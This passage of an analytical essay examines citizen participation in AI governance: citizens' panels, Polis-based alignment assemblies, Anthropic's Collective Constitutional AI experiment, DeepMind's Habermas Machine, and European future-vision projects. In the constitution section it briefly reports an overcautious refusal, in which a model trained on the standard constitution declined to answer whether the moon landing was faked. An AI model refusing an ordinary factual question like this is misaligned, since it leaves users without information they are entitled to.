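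Some of the proposals are worded so blandly that no sensible person would argue for the opposite. The Belgians wrote that "everyone must take responsibility for adapting". The Swiss asked society to "develop and adopt protective measures" for the changing world of work, but didn't name any. They also wanted their new federal AI office to respect Swiss values such as peace and diplomacy.

Other proposals would be controversial in any parliament. Technology companies would oppose the Swiss tax, and probably the proposal to let authors refuse the use of their work by AI. Privacy campaigners might object to the Irish jury's proposal to enrol health data automatically. The Belgians said that the European Union's new AI Act was wrong to treat deepfakes as low-risk, and warned that monopolies in AI could endanger democracy.

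The Belgian examples count against a stronger claim by Petit and Oleart, that the panel served to build support for existing policy that suits large technology companies. Press Club's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* itself said that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the AI Act. Petit and Oleart are more convincing about the process. They report that the organisers changed the mix of speakers for the last weekend because members had seemed too critical of AI, and that none of the more than 40 experts represented trade unions or digital rights groups. Such choices can keep members from hearing criticisms of AI before they vote.

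Something other than consensus may be the main cause of the vague passages. The Belgian organisers discouraged detailed recommendations because they expected technical points to go out of date. The Swiss had a single day to write their proposals. Snohomish had a strict voting rule and still adopted concrete instructions about emails and phone systems, perhaps because its remit was narrow. Researchers could investigate this by keeping every draft. The search for agreement would be a likely cause if proposals lost their numbers and deadlines between the first version and the vote, but probably not if the first versions were just as vague.

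Defenders of assemblies can also reply that a shared condition is valuable because people accept it for different reasons. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county's use of AI altogether. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, wanted to help the county get the most out of it. A rule that the county must tell residents when they are talking to a machine warns sceptics but still lets the county use the machine, so neither Moralez nor Raithatha has to change their mind about AI. Such a rule may look modest, but it could survive a change of government better than one that only half the public accepts.

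This defence works better for safeguards than for goals. People who want different futures can often agree on rules that would be useful in all of them, but not on which future to aim for. That may be another reason the assemblies adopted so many safeguards.

The Irish jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of them (20 of the 24) chose one of the first three, so it could pass even if no juror liked it. Publishing the number who chose each answer would let a minister see how many jurors wanted a regulator and how many would merely accept one.

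Assemblies can record disagreement and still issue a joint text. Snohomish's final report includes the proposals that won between 50% and 80% support, so the council can still read the proposal about replacing workers. The Irish jury added a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The Belgians printed the reasons of members who abstained or voted against a message. One such member thought making polluters pay would mainly punish research, and doubted that anyone could tell whether the polluter was an AI system's developer or its user.

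## Alignment assemblies and the search for shared ground

The Belgian citizens' panel took three weekends to agree on nine messages, and it had room for only 60 people. An alignment assembly can include a thousand because participants usually don't draft a text together. They write short statements on a website and vote on one another's, and software picks out the statements that have support among people with different views. Each statement on the list has its own level of support, and nobody has to accept the whole list.

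### Four opening questions

The Collective Intelligence Project began its alignment assemblies in February 2023. A progress report from nine months later, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, lists four questions for organisers to answer before they start:

1. What outcome are they trying to change?
2. Which public will they ask?
3. What will they ask about?
4. Which tools and process will they use?

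The outcome comes first because the organisers wanted to tie each assembly to a concrete decision. For the assembly with Anthropic, the outcome was a set of written principles for training a chatbot, the public was American adults, the scope was how the chatbot should behave, and the tool was Polis (also written Pol.is). Among the Collective Intelligence Project's other partners in 2023, Creative Commons, the foundation that publishes a family of free copyright licences, wanted to know how to respond when developers train AI on work under those licences, and Taiwan's digital ministry wanted advice on its generative AI policy.

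Starting from a decision makes it more likely that someone can use the answers, but limits what people can ask for. A parent asked how a chatbot should behave can call for honesty or kindness, but can't easily say that she wants fewer chatbots in her children's school. The organisers also concede that most such processes, including their own, are advisory and create little accountability.

### How Polis finds agreement

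Polis is a collective response system, which means software in which participants write statements and vote on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. Organisers write a question and usually add a few "seed" statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of their own.
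3. The software puts the votes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
4. A statistical method called principal components analysis compresses the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together.
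5. A clustering method called k-means divides the people on the map into two to five groups. The software uses whichever number of groups gives the clearest separation.
6. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a given statement. It multiplies these estimates together to get the statement's score.

The software also selects which statements to show people next, giving priority to those that are new, already have support or help to place people on the map.

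The formula for the score is:

Score = the product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Passes count as votes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they keep a single early vote from moving it to 100% or 0%. The table shows two statements that everyone in a group of 80 and a group of 20 has voted on.

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
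|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.54 |

An ordinary count would put A first, but Polis puts B far ahead because only a fifth of the smaller group supports A. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that even one small group can prevent a high score if its members unite against a statement. The scoring is designed to stop a couple of large groups from getting their way.

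The score depends on the number of groups as well as the support within each, though it is easy to mistake for a percentage. A statement with 75% support in each of two large groups scores about 0.56, but about 0.24 with the same support in each of five. Scores are therefore useful for comparing statements within one conversation, but not for comparing how united two publics are.

### Which groups the score protects

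Polis can protect a minority only if it identifies that minority as a group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are blind and all oppose a statement, but Polis splits them evenly between two equal-sized groups based on their other votes. If everyone else agrees with the statement, it has 95% support in both groups and scores about 0.90. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups.

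Another oddity, which *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that the score ignores group size. In the paper's example, one group has 70 members and another has 30, and two statements have 60 supporters each. The first statement has the support of 60% of each group. The second has the support of everyone in the small group but only 30 people, or 43%, in the large one. Without the added 1 and 2, the first statement scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the second scores 0.43 × 1 = 0.43. Polis would therefore rank the second statement higher, even though most of the large group doesn't support it. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group and would rank the first statement higher.

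Blair and colleagues object mainly to relying on a single division into groups. They propose dividing the participants once for each statement, into those who agree with it and those who don't, then scoring the other statements on each division and averaging the scores. The blind participants would have some influence on the scores if any statement set them apart, though one division among hundreds would have little effect on the average. On real data, the new scores were also more robust than those of Polis when many votes were missing.

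There is no neutral way to combine the votes. Konya and colleagues want powerful AI to follow the "will of humanity", which they represent as a matrix with a row for every human being, but they take no firm position on how to combine the rows. This leaves a lot undecided, since in the example with 60 supporters, changing the formula reverses the ranking even though nobody has changed their vote.

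### Ranking risks for OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's pilot with OpenAI used All Our Ideas rather than Polis. All Our Ideas is a website that shows people two statements and asks which they prefer. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans took part over two weeks in June 2023, in a sample that roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Each statement completed a sentence about what participants wanted to ensure as AI is made safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the rest. Each statement's score depends on how often it won and lost.

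| Statement, in shortened form | Score |
|---|---|
| People understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| AI is used to help people and not to hurt them | 64 |
| AI models are dangerous and need regulation like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI should be as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

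Participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements, although the organisers contributed twice as many statements as participants did. The public may have noticed concerns that the organisers missed or put badly, but it could also be that broad statements score higher. The organisers wrote theirs to match specific risks that researchers could test for, such as a model pretending to be human, and almost any specific statement will interest fewer people than the wish that AI should help and not hurt.

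The organisers concluded that people "categorically reject" leaving AI unregulated. But a low score only shows that people preferred other statements, not how many disagreed with this one. Similarly, the demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons came third from the bottom, which doesn't show that people reject strict regulation. Small and colleagues consider paired votes ideal for ranking ideas that participants already accept, but finding out whether they accept them is a different task. Still, a score of 20 is so far below the next lowest that most participants probably did dislike the idea of leaving AI unregulated.

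The statements fell into 15 categories, and the three that scored highest on average concerned oversight, public understanding and governance. Misuse came next and was the highest-scoring specific risk. Six participants then joined a discussion with OpenAI. One who used ChatGPT daily compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to remember routes, and feared that AI would weaken independent thinking in the same way. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider and respond to the findings. In its reply, it accepted that over-reliance on AI needed more thorough testing.

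### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's project with the Collective Intelligence Project in the same year went further, because the company trained a model on the results. Under its method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible responses with a written list of principles, called a constitution, and training makes the responses that fit the principles more likely. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe drawing up another from the votes of 1,002 American adults, after screening out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

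Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers turned the results into a constitution as follows:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
2. Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups and scored each statement.
3. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution. They then took the public's statements in order of score until they had 95 ideas from those too. The last one to get in had a score of 0.723.
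4. They merged similar statements, so that an idea wouldn't carry extra weight just because several people had thought of it.
5. They reworded the statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

A score of 0.723 requires about 85% support in both groups, or unanimous support in one and 72% in the other. A bare majority would have fallen far short, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That description is more accurate for minorities that Polis didn't identify as groups, since their opposition hardly affected the scores.

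The cut-off was also less precise than its three decimal places imply. If votes were spread evenly, each statement would receive about 139, with about 49 from the smaller group, which had just over a third of the participants. If 85% of those 49 people agreed, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, enough to move a score of 0.723 to 0.64 or 0.81. The median statement scored 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many statements were included in the constitution.

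The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, and kept the rest of the training the same. Both were from the Claude Instant generation, so their test scores are now of historical interest, but comparing the two models is still informative.

| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
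| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The two ratings are Elo scores, like those of chess players. The standard model's 22-point lead for harmlessness means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons, a difference that was barely significant. The public model was about as capable as the standard model, slightly less harmless in the raters' judgement, and less biased.

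The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Some of these differences seem to have affected the model. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

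Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to take a side more often. That could still fit the public's principles, since people with strong political views may want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

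The lower bias is harder to interpret. The constitution was the only difference in training, so it must have caused the improvement, but the public's values may not have been the reason. The public constitution was also less repetitive and more positively worded. Anthropic might have got the same improvement by rewriting its own principles in that style, and could have tested this by training a third model on them. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure directly whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this for any specific principle.

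Participants largely agreed with one another. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could therefore transcend partisan divides. But participants agreed at least partly because the statements were general. A conservative and a liberal can both want answers that are "as unbiased and objective as possible" and then disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is biased. The researchers acknowledge this problem and mention asking people to judge specific cases as one possible remedy. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, where people would be most likely to disagree.

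The Collective Intelligence Project has since turned to its international Global Dialogues, and now describes its work as bringing global public input into the development and evaluation of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The international scope addresses one weakness of the 2023 pilots, which asked only Americans about products that people use all over the world. But the eighth dialogue, on jobs and income, was less closely tied to a specific decision than the Anthropic project, where a company was waiting to train a model on the answers.

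### Statements that nobody could act on

In the OpenAI pilot, the organisers screened out duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant statements, as well as statements "that we could not action on". Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." According to the progress report, they reworded or, in some cases, deleted statements that broke these rules. The Anthropic project had a similar rule about relevance. It excluded "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model could not report anything, even if its constitution required it to.

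The organisers' reason was that they wanted the pilot to influence a concrete decision about which risks to develop evaluations for. They chose evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves, because each major concern could have its own test and because policymakers lacked this kind of information. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) quotes OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who called evaluations "actionable and important for AI companies". A company can test whether people rely on its chatbot too much, but no test result would satisfy someone who thinks nobody should have built it. Many such statements would also use up votes that could have helped to rank the risks.

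This is a good reason to leave the statement off a list of tests, but a weaker reason to keep it out of the vote. The organisers also used their assemblies to draw conclusions about the public. Their progress report describes people as "far less divided than policymakers seem to be", and reports that hundreds of statements found consensus for every handful that split opinion. That ratio means much less if organisers can first remove or soften the statements most likely to divide people.

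If 70 of 100 participants welcome AI as long as it has safeguards, and 30 would rather nobody built it, Polis treats them as two groups.

| | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should tell the truth | 67 | 28 | 0.86 |
| Humankind should not build AI | 7 | 27 | 0.10 |

With both statements in the vote, the organisers would report that people want truthful AI and disagree deeply about whether to have AI at all. If the vote left out the statement against building AI, they would report only the agreement. The 28 sceptics who voted for truthfulness were saying what they want from AI if other people build it anyway, not that they accept it.

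The list of principles would probably be the same in both cases, because a score of 0.10 is far below a cut-off like 0.723 and removing one statement doesn't affect the votes on another. The rule therefore does more damage to claims about public opinion than to the constitution or the list of risks. It could still affect the list if the missing statements were the ones that set the sceptics apart. Polis might then spread the sceptics across other groups, and they could no longer block a statement.

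The organisers don't seem to have applied the rule evenly. OpenAI could not enact "sufficient regulations" or repeal existing ones, yet both ideas stayed in the pool. If the organisers deleted the objection to AI, participants could vote to have no rules but could not vote against having AI at all. The closest remaining statement, which compared AI to nuclear weapons, scored only 35, so a call to abandon AI might not have done well either. But paired votes would not have shown how much support it had, because a view that 30% of people hold strongly and the rest reject would rank near the bottom, much like a view that hardly anyone holds.

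Whether the rule is acceptable depends on what the exercise is for. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* notes that observers have asked whether Polis is a tool for surveying a population or for developing consensus. A facilitator helping a group reach agreement may reasonably set aside whatever the group can't act on, but doing the same in a survey biases the result. The project's guide to Polis refers to "the danger of engineering false consensus".

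Snohomish County's assembly compromised by printing its members' environmental proposals in an appendix. An online assembly could do something similar at almost no cost by letting people vote on statements outside the scope of the decision, labelling those statements as such and publishing the results separately. With this approach, OpenAI would still have received its list of risks, and readers would know how many of the people who ranked the risks would prefer to have no AI.

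### Group statements written by AI

Polis can only identify shared ground among statements that someone has already written, and sceptics and enthusiasts may not both like any of them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses AI to write new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, using public policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

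The process resembles an election in which AI supplies the candidates:

1. About five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion. They don't see or talk to one another.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to find the drafts most likely to win support.
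5. The participants rank the winning drafts themselves and write criticisms of the one that comes first.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and choosing one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a large bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Speed may matter more than the machine's modest lead in a large assembly, since the machine needed seconds and the human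 mediators needed several minutes.

The round of criticism helped. In three sets of groups, between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. People might favour a version they have worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote criticisms, but in some cases the machine did not receive them. Participants ranked the revised statements higher when the machine had used their criticisms.

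Participants' own opinions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a review of the work by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), explains that minorities influenced the machine's first-round statements roughly in proportion to their size, and had more influence than that after the criticisms.

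If a participant wants no AI at all, a moderator using the Habermas Machine wouldn't have to delete that opinion or put it to a separate vote, because the model could try to write a statement that takes it into account. But the model might also omit the objection or weaken it until everyone accepts it, and either change would be harder to notice than a deletion under a published rule. With five participants, readers could easily check by comparing the final statement with the original paragraphs, but this would be impractical with a thousand.

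Scale is the largest gap in the evidence. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues note that the experiments involved groups of no more than five, and warn that seeking the approval of much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every level, but the researchers have yet to show that the method works. An objection that one person raises at each table could disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people share it.

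Other researchers doubt whether the machine considers enough options. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether a few drafts from a language model can find common ground among the almost endless statements a group might accept. It argues for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation. Good average results can't guarantee this, because a system may treat minorities fairly in most groups and still ignore one in the group where it matters.

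A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to reach their own conclusions through free discussion. On this reading, Habermas never made consensus the goal. The objection is strongest when a sponsor presents the final statement as what the group thinks, and weaker when the statement is a draft that people go on to argue about.

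People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't get to try a system like the Habermas Machine, and might have liked its statements if they had. But their reluctance is a serious problem for an AI-facilitated assembly about AI, because the people most likely to stay away are those who want less AI, and their absence would make agreement look wider than it is.

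Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would remove most of the work, but people would also lose the chance to learn and change their minds. The outcome would therefore be closer to a prediction of their judgements than to judgements they had considered themselves.

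## Citizens describing whole futures

When people vote on separate statements, as they do in an alignment assembly, the most popular ones may be impossible to combine. Suppose a town is deciding how to care for its elderly residents once robots can do much of the work, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| | Only human carers | A place for everyone who needs one | No tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|
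| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Support | 67% | 67% | 67% |

If human care for everyone would require higher taxes, the town can't have all three things that a majority wants, even though each group's own plan is workable. Residents who had to describe the whole care system would face this problem, because they would need to decide who provides care and who pays for it.

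So a vision adds coherence, or at least makes incoherence easier to spot. It can also convey a way of life. One resident might describe a morning in 2045 when a robot lifts her out of bed and a human carer has time to stay for tea, which she couldn't express by voting for or against human carers. Her vision could also include how the town might get there. But visions don't settle disagreements, so the town would still have three visions, each backed by a third of the voters.

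### Workshops, backcasting and Future Design

The writer Robert Jungk developed future workshops in the 1960s because he thought that governments, companies and their experts had taken over planning the future. Participants begin by criticising the present. They then imagine something better, and during this phase nobody may object that an idea is too expensive or impossible. They wait until the last phase to ask what stands in the way and plan a first project. This delay gives the group time to see what is good about odd ideas. However, people who start from complaints may imagine only the present without its annoyances. For example, a group tired of a clinic's automated phone line might just ask for a better one.

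Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the first steps, whereas forecasting projects current trends forward. The method came out of energy research in the 1970s, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson named it in 1982. A group that wants a four-day working week by 2045 might decide that parliament would have to change employment law by 2040, that several industries would have to complete trials by 2035, and that a ministry should therefore start looking for employers to run them now. If nobody can say what would have to happen by one of the earlier dates, the group has found a gap in its vision. Even a plan with every step filled in could fail, for example if the trials go badly.

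Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others developed in Japan in the 2010s, asks some participants to speak for people who are not yet born. In 2015 the town of Yahaba had some groups of residents plan as themselves and others plan as if they were living there in 2060.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of role-play with real money. Groups of three chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. If they took the larger sum, both amounts on offer to the next group fell by 900 yen. Only 28% of ordinary groups took the smaller sum, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was told to speak for later groups.

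That is a large effect for one instruction, but some of it may be due to participants guessing what the experimenters hoped to see. A group with one advocate for the future also has only two people left to persuade. The game offered just two options, so it tested whether the role makes people more generous towards the future, not whether it helps them imagine one. It also can't show whether anyone can really represent people who don't exist yet.

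### CIVISTI's 69 visions

The fullest early attempt to collect visions from ordinary people and turn them into policy was CIVISTI, which the European Commission funded from 2008 to find new topics for European research. Rask and Damianova (2009), in *Citizen Visions*, describe its first stage, and the project's website reports the later ones:

1. In May and June 2009, panels of about 25 people in each of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) wrote visions of life 30 to 40 years ahead. They had a day and a half and the help of professional facilitators. CIVISTI puts the total at about 175 citizens and 69 visions.
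2. Two research teams read the visions and listed the topics in each.
3. In June 2010, experts and stakeholders met in Sofia to turn the visions into recommendations for research and policy. They produced 30.
4. In October 2010 the panels met again. The citizens first checked the recommendations that came from their own country's visions, then ranked all 30 by importance for their own futures.
5. In January 2011 the organisers presented the results to about 50 policymakers and researchers in the Flemish Parliament.

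The organisers didn't set a subject, but they gave every group the same template. Each vision needed a title, a summary of a few lines, a description of one or two pages, an assessment of its benefits and drawbacks, and a list of what would be needed to achieve it, such as knowledge, policies and skills.

Some groups described a way of life in detail. A Hungarian group described one happy day in 2045, in a world where people work four days a week and speak "World-English", an official language of the European Union. A Belgian group imagined cities for retired people, who live there for free and help the younger generations. Another Belgian group replaced parliaments and governments with technical committees supervised by citizens, which many other citizens would presumably strongly oppose.

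The average vision covered 8.8 of the 37 topics the researchers identified. The narrowest, about a machine that gets energy from water pressure, covered three, and the broadest, about a president of the European Union touring Africa, covered 17. Rask and Damianova conclude that citizens treat the future holistically, while experts tend to specialise. But a vision can mention many topics without fitting them together. One Hungarian vision was closer to a collection of hopes, starting with families and ending in a list of 24 issues for the future.

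Even a vision on a single theme can be hard to interpret. An Austrian group wanted "beaming", or instant transport, to be affordable for everyone, and also wanted services to become more local. The published summary doesn't explain why people who could travel anywhere instantly would need a local doctor. The full text may give a good reason, such as less pressure on big cities, and a facilitator could have found out by asking the group.

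Rask and Damianova also report that 29 visions were mainly about the whole world and only 17 about individuals and families. They take this as a sign that people care about more than their own problems. That may be true, but the organisers had asked for personal, national, European and global issues, and a panel advising the European Union has reason to look beyond personal concerns.

### What was lost on the way to the recommendations

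The visions began to lose detail before the experts met. One Austrian group described schools where machines do most of the teaching, human teachers help with sport and social matters, and gratitude and appreciation replace fear and pressure. Rask and Damianova then listed ten surprising ideas from the visions, the first of which is a virtual education system in which technology replaces teachers. This entry seems to refer to the Austrian vision, but it leaves out both the human teachers and the change in how a school feels. An expert who relied on the list might have recommended research on teaching software, believing that this was what the Austrian group wanted.

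The topic count loses information in a similar way, because it records what a vision is about but not what its writers wanted. "Employment and new modes of work" was one of the seven most discussed topics. One Belgian group wanted the available work shared out so that everyone had a job and could choose their hours, and a fixed wage for stay-at-home parents. A research programme can fund a study of new modes of work without advancing what this group wanted.

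The results were fairly conventional. *Citizen Visions on Science, Technology and Innovation*, from the Institute of Technology Assessment, which ran the Austrian part of the project, reports that citizens and experts strongly favoured sustainable solutions, such as attractive public transport and eco-cities. An ordinary survey would probably have found support for both.

The second round of meetings was a safeguard because the people who had written a vision could reject a recommendation that misread it. They could do less about omissions, since the organisers asked them only to judge 30 recommendations. The organisers could easily have also given each group its original text and asked it to underline every sentence that no recommendation covered.

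### CIMULACT and the cost of scale

A successor project, CIMULACT, repeated the exercise in 30 countries. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *CIMULACT*, more than 1,000 citizens wrote visions in the winter of 2015–16. Citizens, stakeholders and experts then turned these into 23 suggested research topics, which more than 3,400 people checked, added to and ranked online. Fraunhofer ISI's *Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020 (CIMULACT)* reports 179 visions.

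CIMULACT improved on CIVISTI by letting citizens help turn their visions into research topics, but it had to compress the visions much more. It had almost eight visions for every research topic, while CIVISTI had about two for every recommendation. When eight visions are merged, the particular way of life that one group described is likely to be lost. CORDIS's *Engaging all of Europe in shaping our future* lists themes that recurred across countries, such as equality, holistic health, education and harmony with nature, but these are so broad that almost anyone could have named them.

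Over 3,400 people took part in the online check, about three times as many as had written visions, so most of them can't have written one. Someone who has never seen a vision can judge whether a research topic is worth funding but, unlike CIVISTI's panels, can't also judge whether it is faithful to what the citizens of Malta or Romania had in mind.

The European Union has since begun collecting visions without the workshops. Through the EU Policy Lab's *Our Futures*, thousands of Europeans have contributed stories about the Europe they would like in 2040, and analysts search the stories for trends and shared challenges. Readers can look up the stories themselves, so they can still find details that the analysts' summaries leave out. But people who write alone may never discuss their plans with the neighbours who would have to pay for them.

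### Recent workshops on AI

CIVISTI and CIMULACT asked about the future in general, while two recent projects asked specifically about AI. In both AI projects, participants or researchers struggled to turn ideas into action.

Researchers at the University of Southampton held three workshops on AI agents in 2024 and 2025. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight members of the public attended the first workshop and six attended the second, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. The participants completed stories about an agent, then built 14 models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how these might help or harm a community.

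At the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and non-profits worked in five groups. Each group placed two or three of the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed whether they would work and what they would need. Schneiders and colleagues call this problem "translation". They learned something about feasibility but concluded each idea would need its own studies, prototypes and rounds of feedback before anyone could build it.

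The translation may have been harder because each workshop had new participants, so nobody in the third could explain why a model looked the way it did or which part mattered most to its maker. Schneiders and colleagues recognise this and would keep the same people involved throughout in future. Even a perfect translation would have had limits, because an agent with a story attached is a vision of a product. It leaves open who owns the agent and what people do with the time it saves.

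The other project did ask participants to describe a whole world. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about how much of an AI system its developers should make public. The 75 registered participants were specialists invited by the organisers or nominated by other participants. More than half worked at universities, and most lived in the United States, though some came from Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Europe. The workshop shows what happens to a vision when people try to act on it, though it can't show what a broad public wants.

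The organisers asked small groups to look ten years ahead and "picture the world you want to live in", then to work backwards to what would make it possible, a method called backcasting. The groups broadly agreed on the future they wanted, a world of shared prosperity in which people lead dignified lives and AI strengthens human connection, democracy and the environment. They disagreed about how to reach it. Some proposals would legally compel companies to open their models, while others would limit openness where it could cause harm. Some would spread open models as widely as possible, and others would first make sure that ordinary people could use them.

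Smith and colleagues designed the workshop to avoid forcing a consensus, which made these conflicts easier to see. The conflicts suggest that the earlier agreement, like much of the agreement on Anthropic's public constitution, depended on general wording. Backcasting is useful here because it exposes disagreements that a well-written vision can hide.

### Do citizens imagine what experts don't?

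One argument for asking citizens is that they raise things experts miss. CIMULACT's *Outlooks of Citizens-Based Future-Oriented Agenda Setting* (2018), a briefing for policymakers, describes experts as focused on technology and the economy, and asserts that their reports "systematically" ignore well-being and work-life balance. It also says that experts expect society to adapt to new technology, while citizens want education to prepare people to shape it.

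Rosa, Gudowsky and Repo (2021), in *Sensemaking and lens-shaping*, measured the difference by comparing CIMULACT's report with 15 reports by experts and institutions. They used topic modelling, in which software finds sets of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each set. They chose to have 20 topics and named them after their main keywords. The topics below differ most clearly. For some of them, the expert average leaves out one report with an unusually high share.

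| Topic | Share of CIMULACT's report | Average share of expert reports |
|---|---|---|
| Food and energy systems | 47.7% | 8.3% |
| Public services using data | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Development of Europe's regions and cities | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Global economic change | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| New materials | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| National economic growth | 0.2% | 2.2% |

These are big differences in emphasis, but they don't show that the citizens raised new topics, because experts wrote about all 20. An earlier comparison also found overlap. Researchers read the reports themselves and identified 16 of CIMULACT's 23 topics as the ones that best matched the expert reports or that those reports covered most.

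The largest figure may also reflect wording more than priorities. Only two of the 20 main keywords for "food and energy systems" are specifically about food or energy. The others include "make", "part", "order" and "process", which could appear in a report on any subject. Experts also helped write CIMULACT's research topics, so its report doesn't reflect only what citizens think.

However, topic modelling would probably miss an original idea. Rosa and colleagues point out that unusual ideas tend to come from niches and disappear when software looks for common patterns. The CIVISTI visions themselves contain better candidates for original ideas. One Austrian group proposed professional companions for dying people and their families, and another proposed a "death passport" that would record a person's wishes about the end of life. Living wills already existed in 2009, so the passport wasn't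 entirely new, but death matters to everyone and research programmes could easily overlook it.

A more serious difficulty is that the citizens and experts had different assignments. CIMULACT asked citizens what kind of life they wanted, while most of the experts were writing reports for institutions about trends, technologies and markets. The openness workshop gives a rough idea of how specialists respond to the citizens' assignment. They talked about community, human connection, dignity and sustainability, much as CIMULACT's citizens had. They may have been unusually inclined to, because the organisers had sought out people with experience of equality, human rights and sustainability. Still, a good part of what CIMULACT attributes to being a citizen probably comes from the question citizens were asked.

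CIMULACT's claim that citizens want to spread decisions across many places has independent support. Campos and Limão (2025) found a similar wish in citizens' imagined futures of democracy, where people take part in decisions as part of daily life rather than in distant institutions. The wish therefore recurs among citizens, but the study had no matching group of experts, so it can't show that experts lack it. A fair test would ask citizens and experts to fill in the same template and have judges rate the visions without knowing who wrote them.

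### Time horizons and very capable AI

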